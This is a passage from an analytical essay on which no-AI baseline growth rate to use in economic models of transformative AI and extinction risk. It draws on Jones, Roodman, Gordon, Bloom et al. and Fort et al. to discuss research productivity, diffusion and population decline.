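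The acceleration is slow because the tasks that machines cannot yet do limit total output. They estimate that even unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise output by only 18 percent. In another version of the model, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth in that version starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030, so it clearly describes transformative AI.

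The main simulation could serve as a baseline that excludes transformative AI but keeps ordinary automation. A baseline that excluded all new automation would be far lower. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. A modeller who projects the historical 2 percent growth rate forward is therefore assuming a great deal of future automation, some of which will presumably use AI.

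Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary and rest on fragile measurements. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as they measured, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their simulation also assumes that the population grows 1 percent a year indefinitely. If some tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to a low rate tied to how fast people improve at their own work, though the decline would not show for about 75 years. Jones and Tonetti put that rate of human improvement at 0.5 percent a year, by introspection.

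| Model | Growth without transformative AI | Basis | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, simple model | Zero once AI is off | Simplification | None |
| Jones, richer model | 2 percent | Matches the US record | None |
| Houlden | 2 percent | Some growth is likely without AI | Zero |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 1.75 percent | "Historical data" | None |
| Jones, safety spending | Not set | AI arrives in any case | None |
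| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Any constant positive rate | Set from outside | Faster growth, stagnation |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2 percent, rising to 2.5 by 2075 (includes AI as ordinary automation) | Past automation | Faster automation, tasks that stay human |

### Why the tolerated risks differ so widely

The gap between 1.75 and 2 percent explains almost none of the disagreement between these models. Using 1.75 percent instead of 2 percent in Jones's richer model raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. At the same γ, with a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts a risk of about 0.001 percent. Jones's formula gives 7.8 percent with the same inputs.

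Most of the difference comes from how the models value life. Jones directly sets the value of a year of life at six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and assign zero welfare to life at that minimum. Their published results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, which appears to be American consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption at γ = 2, and about 430 at γ = 1.5.

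In their γ = 1.5 example, a survival level of two dollars a day would raise the tolerated extinction risk from 0.28 percent to almost 8 percent. Removing all ordinary growth would raise it only to 0.38 percent. Their very low tolerance for extinction risk is therefore little evidence for or against 1.75 percent as a baseline growth rate, and differences between their cutoffs and Jones's would mostly reflect different assumptions about the value of life.

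## Why is two percent the usual assumption?

Modellers who assume that incomes would grow about 2 percent a year without transformative AI are extending the American record. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that US income per person, measured in 2009 prices, rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Throughout that period, it stayed close to a path rising 2 percent a year. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) says that extending this path "has worked out very well historically", but gives reasons to be careful about doing it again.

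### How steady the American record is

| Period | US growth of income per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

These figures come from Jones's 2015 review, which compares years at the peak of the business cycle so that recessions don't distort the averages. Even the Great Depression had little effect on the long-run growth path. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak.

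The differences between periods still matter for a forecast to 2100. Over 75 years, income would grow 3.7-fold at the 1870–1929 rate and 5.2-fold at the 1929–2007 rate. An economist in 1929 who extended the average rate since 1870 would have put income in 2007 about 30 percent too low. A trend line fitted to 1880–1929 misses income in 1987 by only about 5 percent. Both errors are small for such long forecasts, but 150 years of data contain only two separate 75-year periods for testing them.

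### Other countries and earlier centuries

Few other rich countries have grown so steadily. *Long term economic growth rates* (freerangestats.info, 2026) compares each country's income since 1900 with a line of constant growth. Denmark stayed fairly close to its line except during the Second World War. Britain recovered badly from the First World War and later grew faster. Japan's income collapsed in the Second World War, recovered strongly and then stagnated. Banque de France (2015) likewise describes growth in the advanced economies between 1890 and 2012 as strong but uneven.

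Much of the fast growth in Europe and Japan after 1945 was catch-up with the United States, which stopped while their incomes were still well below the American level. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015) find that the euro area, Britain and Japan stopped converging on the United States after 1990. Japan's income per person peaked at 85 percent of the American level in 1995, then fell to about 75 percent, roughly where Western Europe has been since 1980.

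Economists also chose the United States as the frontier with hindsight. British and American incomes were equal in about 1880, according to the estimates in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), and Americans were 26 percent richer by 1907–09. An economist in 1870 would probably have picked Britain as the frontier, and Britain then grew more slowly than the United States for a long time. Using the eventual leader's record therefore probably makes frontier growth look a little faster than anyone could have expected. The early data are also shaky, since no country has official statistics covering all of GDP before 1900.

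Further back, growth of 2 percent a year disappears altogether. Jones gives these averages for Western Europe and the United States combined:

| Period | Income per person, percent a year | Population, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 |

World average income rose 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, or only about 1.3 percent a year, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). The 2 percent figure therefore describes one country's growth over 150 years, and whether that growth will last depends on what caused it.

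### From researchers to growth

Most goods can serve only one user at a time. To give a million workers computers, a firm has to buy a million of them, but someone only has to write a spreadsheet program once for all the workers to use it. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property of ideas in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Because everyone can use the same idea, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

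An idea production function describes how fast that stock grows. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones writes it as

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Income per person is proportional to A^σ, where σ measures how much ideas raise output.

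The long-run growth rate follows in three steps.

1. Income per person grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas.
2. The stock of ideas can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. The first part rises at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of ideas. The two cancel out when ideas grow λ/β times as fast as researchers.
3. Income per person therefore grows at λσ/β times the growth rate of researchers. This fraction is the scale effect, κ, so

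long-run income growth = κ × growth rate of the number of researchers.

If κ is one-third, for example, the number of researchers has to grow 3 percent a year for income to grow 1 percent a year. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. This means the combined population of all the countries producing ideas, since countries such as Singapore and Luxembourg benefit from discoveries made elsewhere.

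Romer's original theory assumed that β was zero. The growth rate of ideas is then just R^λ, so a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth forever, even without population growth. The theory also implies that more researchers produce faster growth, but productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s despite a huge increase in research. Jones reports an estimate of about 3 for β in the US economy.

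With β at 3, a constant number of researchers would still make discoveries, but progress would slow. If the stock of ideas were growing 1 percent a year today, its growth rate would fall to about 0.3 percent in 75 years. The stock would be 48 percent larger by then, while in Romer's theory it would more than double.

### What produced the 2 percent

Jones calculates that population growth produced only about 15 percent of America's 2 percent growth rate, less than one might expect if long-run growth depends on population growth.

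| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Equipment adds nothing to this list because it has grown in line with output. Americans averaged about 4 years of education in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, a gain of slightly under one year per decade. Each extra year makes a worker roughly 5 to 7 percent more productive, so schooling raised productivity by about 0.5 percent a year. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent after 1950, mainly because more women took jobs.

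The figure for talent reflects falling discrimination. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60 percent in 2010. Jones uses an estimate that opening up jobs to women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, but stresses that other changes in how well the economy uses its resources are very uncertain.

That leaves 1 percentage point of growth from new ideas, which Jones divides between population growth and the rising share of researchers. If κ is one-third and the labour force grows 1 percent a year, population growth accounts for about 0.3 points and the rising share of researchers for the rest.

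Every source in the table except population growth eventually runs out. People can't spend their whole lives in school, and the shares of people who work or do research can't exceed 100 percent. If the other four stopped contributing, growth would fall to 0.3 percent a year, and incomes would take more than two centuries to double. Using 0.3 percent instead of 2 percent in Jones's model of AI and extinction would raise the risk cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 10.3 percent. That overstates the difference, because growth would not fall that far at once.

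#### How firm is the 0.3 percent?

The split between population and research share depends heavily on κ, which economists cannot measure directly. Official counts of research employment provide a rough check. In the United States and the OECD as a whole, they grew by 2.1 to 4.1 percent a year in different periods since 1981. If growth in research employment in that range produced the 1 point of growth from ideas, κ would be between 0.24 and 0.48. Population growth of 1 percent a year would then sustain income growth of about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year.

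Official counts may be wrong, however. For instance, they mostly leave out the work of starting new firms. Jones allows that research, if measured properly, might not have become more common. Population growth would then account for the entire 1 point and κ would be 1, but long-run growth would still be only half the historical rate.

The schooling figure is also uncertain. In official data for American businesses since 1948, which Jones used in the 2015 review, changes in the make-up of the workforce, including education, account for only 0.3 points of growth. But for this theory to produce a permanent 2 percent with 1 percent population growth, almost all the other gains would have to be measurement errors, and the population is unlikely to keep growing that fast.

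#### How long the temporary sources could last

Some of these sources of growth are already fading. The shares of young Americans finishing high school and four-year college have levelled off since the 1990s, at about 85 and 33 percent. Without the contribution from schooling, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. If the share of people in work also stopped rising, growth would be 1.3 percent, close to the 1.25 percent at which the slowdown path settles.

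The number of researchers has much more room to grow. The world has more than 7 billion people but the equivalent of fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two per thousand people. To keep adding 0.7 percentage points to growth for another century, the research share would have to rise about sevenfold, to roughly one person in a hundred. Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. Women, who make up only about 12 percent of American inventors, are another large source of untapped talent.

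Once the research share stops rising, the slowdown could take from about a decade to more than a century, depending on β. Jones considers an economy in which the stock of ideas grows 2 percent a year at first and 1 percent in the long run. Growth falls halfway to its long-run rate in 14 years if β is 3, in 41 years if β is 1, and in about 200 years if β is 0.2, an estimate based on computer chips.

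The theory gives good reason to doubt that 2 percent growth can last forever, but much weaker reason to expect growth of 0.3 percent this century. Whether growth slows in the 2030s or the 2130s matters a lot to a planner who discounts the future.

### Could 2 percent be too low?

Growth has sped up over thousands of years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fits a model to estimates of total world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model allows growth to rise as the economy gets larger and includes random shocks. In its median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063.

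The acceleration comes from reinvestment in technology. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. In the next generation, people invest the same share of output, which is now four times as large, so they add four units of each input instead of one. Each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

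Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working beyond some point. When Roodman used only earlier data to predict later output, the model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it after 1990. In another version, growth used up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse.

Earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

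Income growth stopped accelerating partly because population growth did. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the long-run formula, population growth rose with output, so income growth could rise too. Then richer parents began having fewer children. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* makes this point about an earlier model by Michael Kremer, which matched population data going back a million years but stopped fitting the data a couple of centuries ago.

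Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change in family size to explain how thousands of years of accelerating growth gave way to 150 years of steady growth at the frontier. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the model gives a 50 percent chance of world output growing at least 30 percent a year by 2043. But models in which ideas get harder to find and extra output no longer leads to extra people do not predict any acceleration since 1880.

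Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, is more optimistic. In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, he argues that the slowdown of the past 50 years is an exception to a long-term pattern of acceleration, because people get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. If only difficulty mattered, hunter-gatherers would have made the fastest progress. This is a fair objection to anyone who looks only at difficulty, but Jones's theory already explains the early acceleration through population growth. It doesn't imply that acceleration will resume when the population stops growing.

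US growth also has not sped up over 150 years of automation, as Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, and machines that did research could restore the old feedback by turning extra output into extra researchers. But the baseline without transformative AI excludes such machines. The long history of acceleration is therefore a better argument for assuming very fast growth with transformative AI than for assuming more than 2 percent without it.

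## Is growth in the richest economies slowing?

In most rich countries, output per hour worked is growing much more slowly than it did in the early 2000s. US growth also slowed after 2007, but has since returned to roughly its post-war average. Because the United States usually represents the frontier, anyone choosing a no-AI baseline has to judge whether that recovery will last, which depends on why growth slowed.

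Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Income per person also depends on how many hours the average person works, so the two can diverge for a while. Over decades, though, rising productivity accounts for most of the growth in incomes.

### The United States and the rest

| Economy and period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| United States, 1947–2026 | 2.2 |
| United States, 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
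| United States, 2019–2026 | 2.3 |
| Euro area, 2019–2026 | 0.3 |
| European Union, 2024 | 0.2 |
| European Union, 2025 (early estimate) | 1.4 |
| Median OECD country, 2001–2007 | 1.8 |
| Median OECD country, 2024 | 0.4 |

Output per hour in the euro area rose only 2 percent in the seven years to early 2026, while in American businesses outside farming it rose about 17 percent in slightly less time. In the third quarter of 2026, the American figure was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The euro area figure comes from The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), which adjusts for Ireland, where the accounts of foreign multinationals make output very erratic.

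The slowdown is widespread. Output per hour grew less than 1 percent in over half of OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that European growth picked up in 2025, but this followed a fall of 0.9 percent in 2023 and almost no growth in 2024.

Europe and Japan also have plenty of room for catch-up growth. The OECD (2026) puts output per hour at about three-quarters of the American level in the European Union and slightly below two-thirds in Japan. A worldwide shortage of new ideas might slow growth at the frontier, but it can't explain why Europe is falling further behind.

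The recovery in American productivity growth is less than seven years old, and a similar burst between 1996 and 2004 faded. AI may account for part of the current burst, though the Federal Reserve economists who studied it think most of it has other causes. Neither these few years nor the 12 weak years before them are enough to tell whether frontier growth will stay at 2 percent or has permanently slowed.

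### Used-up gains, services and missing output

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the fastest growth came from changes that could happen only once. Homes got electricity and running water, cars and trucks replaced horses, and most children began to finish school. Later inventions have changed fewer parts of life. Gordon regards the burst of productivity growth in 1996–2004 as temporary and expects growth to return, at best, to its slower pace of 1973–1996.

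*Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress site, contrasts this view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen also thinks Americans have used up the easy gains, but he expects the slowdown to end eventually. The historical record alone can't settle which view is right, because under both, a long period of slow growth comes first.

The economist Dietrich Vollrath thinks the slowdown is largely a result of success. In *Fully Grown* (2020), Vollrath attributes most of it to smaller families and to education levels that are rising more slowly, and a smaller part to the shift from goods to services. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as health care and education, where productivity tends to rise slowly.

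Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. If people spend half their income on each, overall growth is 2 percent. When services reach four-fifths of spending, growth falls to 1.4 percent, although neither industry has slowed. The shift to services alone can never push growth below 1 percent, so it supports a path where growth slows but not one where it eventually stops.

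Recent American data fit this explanation badly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has grown only 0.3 percent a year in manufacturing since the end of 2019, compared with 2.3 percent in all nonfarm business. The Bureau measures output differently in the two series, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap, so for now productivity growth is coming mainly from outside manufacturing.

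Another possibility is that growth slowed less than the statistics suggest. GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free services such as online search and maps. In 2017, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson compared those benefits with the output the United States had lost because productivity growth slowed after 2004. By the mid-2010s, the loss was nearly $3 trillion a year, far more than researchers' estimates of the value of the free services. Europeans use the same search engines and maps as Americans, so these unmeasured benefits can't explain the gap between them either.

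Another explanation is that the best firms grow, and their methods spread, more slowly than they used to. This is now the main alternative to the idea that discoveries are getting harder to make.

### How Bloom and his co-authors measure research productivity

Most of the evidence that discoveries are getting harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which had already circulated as a 2017 working paper. They start from an identity:

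economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth per unit of research effort. If it were constant, as many growth models assume, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Measure the output of research as a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage rise in total factor productivity, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip.
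2. Divide research spending by the average pay of men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers.
3. Divide the growth rate by the effective number of researchers.

Dividing by pay matters because researchers' wages rise as the economy grows. Without it, research productivity would seem to fall even if each researcher contributed as much to growth as ever. Dividing by pay also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

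| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
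| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold |

The chip figures concern Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, 35 percent a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at more than 30 chip makers and equipment suppliers, and found that the same doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of counting relevant research across the industry give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold.

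For crops, the larger numbers include only research on better seeds, while the smaller ones also include work on pests and weeds. The choice can change the conclusion. The productivity of cotton research fell by a factor of almost four on the narrow measure but rose by about two-thirds on the broad one.

Research productivity is harder to measure in medicine. For heart disease and cancer, the paper compares years of life saved with the number of publications on the disease. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But publications are a poor measure of effort if scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work. Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a field can get easier before they get harder.

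Research productivity could fall in every existing field while the economy kept growing by opening new ones, as electricity followed steam. But research productivity across the whole economy, which counts growth from new fields as well as old ones, has also fallen, halving about every 13 years. Within companies listed on the stock market, it fell by an average of about 9 percent a year after 1980.

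Nearly all of the measured decline in research productivity comes from the increase in research. Of the 41-fold fall for the whole economy, rising research effort accounts for a factor of 23 and slower productivity growth for less than a factor of 2. Growth did not speed up as research increased, which is evidence against Romer's theory but not direct evidence that researchers have become worse at making discoveries.

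#### Why chips are less of a warning than they seem

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but diminishing returns are weaker in chips. Forecasts depend on β in the idea production function, which measures how much harder research gets for each percent of progress. In chips, research productivity fell 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5 percent a year while total factor productivity grew about 1.5 percent, so β is above 3.

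Chip research became so much harder because an enormous increase in research effort produced so much progress. The problem is more serious for the economy as a whole, which makes much less progress for the same increase in difficulty.

### Counting patents instead of growth

Bloom and his co-authors infer how many new ideas researchers produce from growth, so they can't distinguish a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. If plant breeders developed better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

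Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate the two steps by using patents to measure ideas directly. They linked American patents to confidential Census records on nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Earlier researchers had mostly studied manufacturers or publicly listed companies. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, so a study limited to them would miss most of the recent inventions.

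#### From research to patents

Inflation-adjusted spending on research and development (R&D) roughly tripled over the period, and patents rose even faster. By the 2010s, firms got about one and a half times as many patents per dollar of R&D as in the late 1970s. Among listed companies, patents per dollar fell, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline.

The ratio might rise simply because firms patent more trivial inventions. Fort and her co-authors therefore also count breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than they started.

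They also found that a 10 percent increase in a given firm's R&D went with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more by the 2010s.

Their remaining test is less favourable. They tested whether the average firm produced fewer patents over time for a given amount of research, using 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample. They found a clear long-term decline in only two, but one was the most conventional combination, which compares ordinary patents with R&D spending. Fort and her co-authors acknowledge that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find.

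#### From patents to growth

For the second step, they compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker over five-year periods. Firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster increased their sales per worker 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. If anything, the link between a firm's ideas and its own growth has become stronger.

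The growth that patenting firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. In a related calculation for total sales, new patents accounted for about 27 percent of these firms' growth over the 40 years, and for 2 to 3 percentage points in each five-year period after 2002. Factors other than patents and hiring added 8 points in 2002–2007, then subtracted 3 in the next five years and 1 in the five after that.

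The size of this decline depends heavily on the starting year. By the end of the data, common growth in sales per worker was close to its 1977–1982 level, and that earlier period included two recessions. Some of the peak is an artefact, because the Census Bureau began collecting sales data for finance only in 1992. The firm data therefore show a fall from the high growth of the 1990s more clearly than they show a 40-year decline.

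Fort and her co-authors suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. They don't measure this directly, so it is a guess about what caused the common decline. The data cover only sales by companies' American establishments, and American companies have moved production and profits abroad.

### How much do the two papers disagree?

Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so steady growth needs only a steady flow of ideas. In Fort's data, each patent counts as an idea, however much it adds to productivity.

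Research productivity in Bloom's sense can fall even as patents per dollar of R&D rise. Suppose the stock of ideas doubles while each unit of research produces 50% more ideas than before. Each unit then increases the stock by only three-quarters of the percentage it used to. To keep that percentage constant, each unit would have to produce twice as many ideas as before.

Fort and her co-authors recognise that getting more patents from R&D doesn't guarantee a higher growth rate of ideas. They report that the total stock of patents has been growing faster, which counts against the simple claim that ideas are running out. But if research productivity had been constant in Bloom's sense, tripling research should have tripled that growth rate, and an increase alone doesn't show that it tripled.

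Patents also leave out many ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and can't patent others. Those unpatented ideas may be the ones that have become scarce. The statistical links may not be causal either, since a firm with good prospects might increase both its R&D and its patenting.

Bloom and Jones both commented on the work before it came out, and neither appears to have published a reply. Their own paper already concedes part of the argument, saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort also answers yes to that question, so the dispute is mainly about the cause.

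### Are markets the bottleneck?

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* goes further than Fort and attributes slower growth to markets. Its argument relies on allocative efficiency, which is how much of an economy's business goes to its most productive firms. If an industry has two firms with equal numbers of workers, and one produces $150,000 per worker and the other $100,000, the average is $125,000. If the more productive firm grows to employ 60 percent of the workers, the average rises to $130,000, a gain of 4 percent without any new invention.

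This kind of growth has weakened in the United States. As Asterisk recounts, the economists Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in 2017 that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model of competition between leading and lagging firms to test several possible causes of the decline in business dynamism, including taxes, subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They found that almost all of the decline came from laggards catching up with leaders more slowly.

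Asterisk's conclusion that markets no longer reward innovative firms is harder to reconcile with Fort's results, because firms that patent more still grow faster than other patenting firms. The part of growth that weakened was common to all patenting firms. That pattern fits slow diffusion of ideas between firms better than it fits inventors failing to sell their own inventions. The essay also relies on an early version of Fort's paper for its claim that breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. The 2026 version reports a much weaker result, a surge that partly reversed.

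*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the Washington think tank where Goldschlag works, lists research on three things that might have slowed the spread of ideas. Market leaders with political connections innovate less, though federal regulation alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of dynamism. Slower workforce growth has reduced the number of new firms. Methods used by the most productive firms now take longer to reach other firms.

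Competition may also be making ideas lose their value faster. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that an extra dollar of R&D raised a firm's productivity by more than it used to. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), they also found that research became obsolete much faster as rivalry between firms increased. If so, each firm gains a lot from its own research but soon loses the advantage, so it has to keep spending to hold its place. Across the economy, that could look much like ideas getting harder to find.

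### What each explanation implies for the next century

If Bloom and his co-authors are right, growth depends on how fast research effort can keep rising. For decades, research effort has grown fast enough to sustain 2 percent growth despite falling research productivity. To keep growth constant, research effort would have to go on doubling every 13 years, a more than 50-fold increase by 2100.

Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which falls far short of that. If research effort stopped rising, most of today's growth from new ideas would be gone by 2100, but few people expect that to happen so suddenly.

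Slow diffusion, by contrast, reduces growth only while the average firm is falling further behind the best firms. Suppose the average firm used to be five years behind and is now ten years behind. At 2 percent growth, the extra five years leave output about 10 percent lower than it would have been, but growth returns to 2 percent once the lag stops lengthening. A modeller who blames diffusion for the weak years after 2007 therefore needs a reason to think the lag will keep lengthening before extending 1.5 percent growth to 2100.

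Governments might also reverse the damage, for example by making it easier for new firms to enter or for workers to take their knowledge to a rival. The OECD estimates that output per hour in its member countries would be 10 to 20 percent higher if growth had continued at its pace before 2007. Recovering a 15 percent loss over 20 years would add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth during that period. That would be a large gain for Europe, but the boost would then end, so it would do little to raise growth late in the century.

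A reversal is less likely if Gordon's explanation is right, because a home can gain running water only once. His explanation implies slower growth than in the past but gives no particular reason for growth to stop. If mismeasurement has caused GDP to understate people's gains, and will continue to, the baseline should be higher than the official figures suggest, because the planner cares about welfare rather than measured output.

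These explanations can all be partly true, and given the strong evidence for slow diffusion, falling research productivity probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. But it matters more than slow diffusion for a baseline that runs to 2100, because better diffusion can only bring firms closer to the frontier. New ideas are needed to keep moving the frontier, and the huge increase in research since the 1930s has not made it move faster.

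## Does growth stop if the population shrinks?

A growing population supplied part of that increase in research. Most rich countries now have too few births to keep their populations from eventually shrinking, and much of the rest of the world is heading the same way. In the paper that the levelling-off path comes from, Jones shows that under standard growth theories, if the population keeps falling forever, income per person stops growing while the population shrinks toward zero. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

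### How a shrinking population creates a ceiling

In the model, income per person rises only with the stock of ideas, and everyone has some chance of discovering new ideas while doing ordinary work. The population, and therefore the number of potential discoverers, falls at a constant rate, η.

In the older growth theory, where ideas don't get harder to find, the growth rate is proportional to the population. If income grows 2 percent a year at first and the population falls 1 percent a year, growth falls to 1.98 percent after one year and to 1 percent after about 70. The logarithm of income rises by a total of 2 percent divided by 1 percent, or 2, so income approaches e² times today's level, or about 7.4 times.

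If ideas get harder to find, the ceiling is much lower. In an example with the same rates of growth and decline, Jones sets the scale effect, κ, at one-third. The calculation is easiest to follow using the cube of income, because at this value each researcher adds the same amount to it every year, however advanced the economy is.

1. Set today's income at 1, so its cube is also 1. When income grows 2 percent, its cube grows about 6 percent, so today's population adds 0.06 to the cube in a year.
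2. Each later year's population is 1 percent smaller and adds 1 percent less. The additions over all future years sum to 0.06/0.01, or 6.
3. The cube rises from 1 to 7, so income rises to 7^(1/3), or about 1.9 times today's level.

For other values, with g₀ as the initial growth rate,

ceiling = [1 + g₀/(κη)]^κ

If the population fell only 0.5 percent a year, the ceiling would be 2.4 times today's income. If κ were 1 instead, it would be 3 times today's income. The formula assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work. Allowing for some duplication raises the ceiling in the main example to about two and a half times today's income, because losing a researcher then slows research less.

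A population that falls 1 percent a year forever does as much research in total as today's population would do in 100 years. Its income therefore can't rise above the level a constant population would reach in a century, which is 1.9 times today's. A constant population's income would keep rising after that, ever more slowly, reaching 3.1 times today's level after 500 years. The ceiling exists because the population keeps shrinking, so even a small population would have no ceiling if its size stayed constant.

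| Years from now | Steady path | Older theory | Levelling-off path | Growth on levelling-off path, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.61 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Eventually | No limit | 7.4 | 1.91 | 0 |

The growth rate on the levelling-off path halves in 13 years, but income approaches its ceiling slowly. It makes half of its eventual gain in about 43 years and three-quarters in a century. For a similar example that starts at 1 percent growth, Jones reports that the first half of the gain in ideas takes 85 to 133 years. Those figures match a population falling 0.5 percent a year, but the example states a 1 percent decline, for which the same formula gives 49 to 73 years.

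### When will the world's population start to fall?

The world's population is still growing, whereas the example has it falling from today. The UN (2024) expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100, a total fall of about 1 percent. On the levelling-off path, the population falls that much in the first year. The UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

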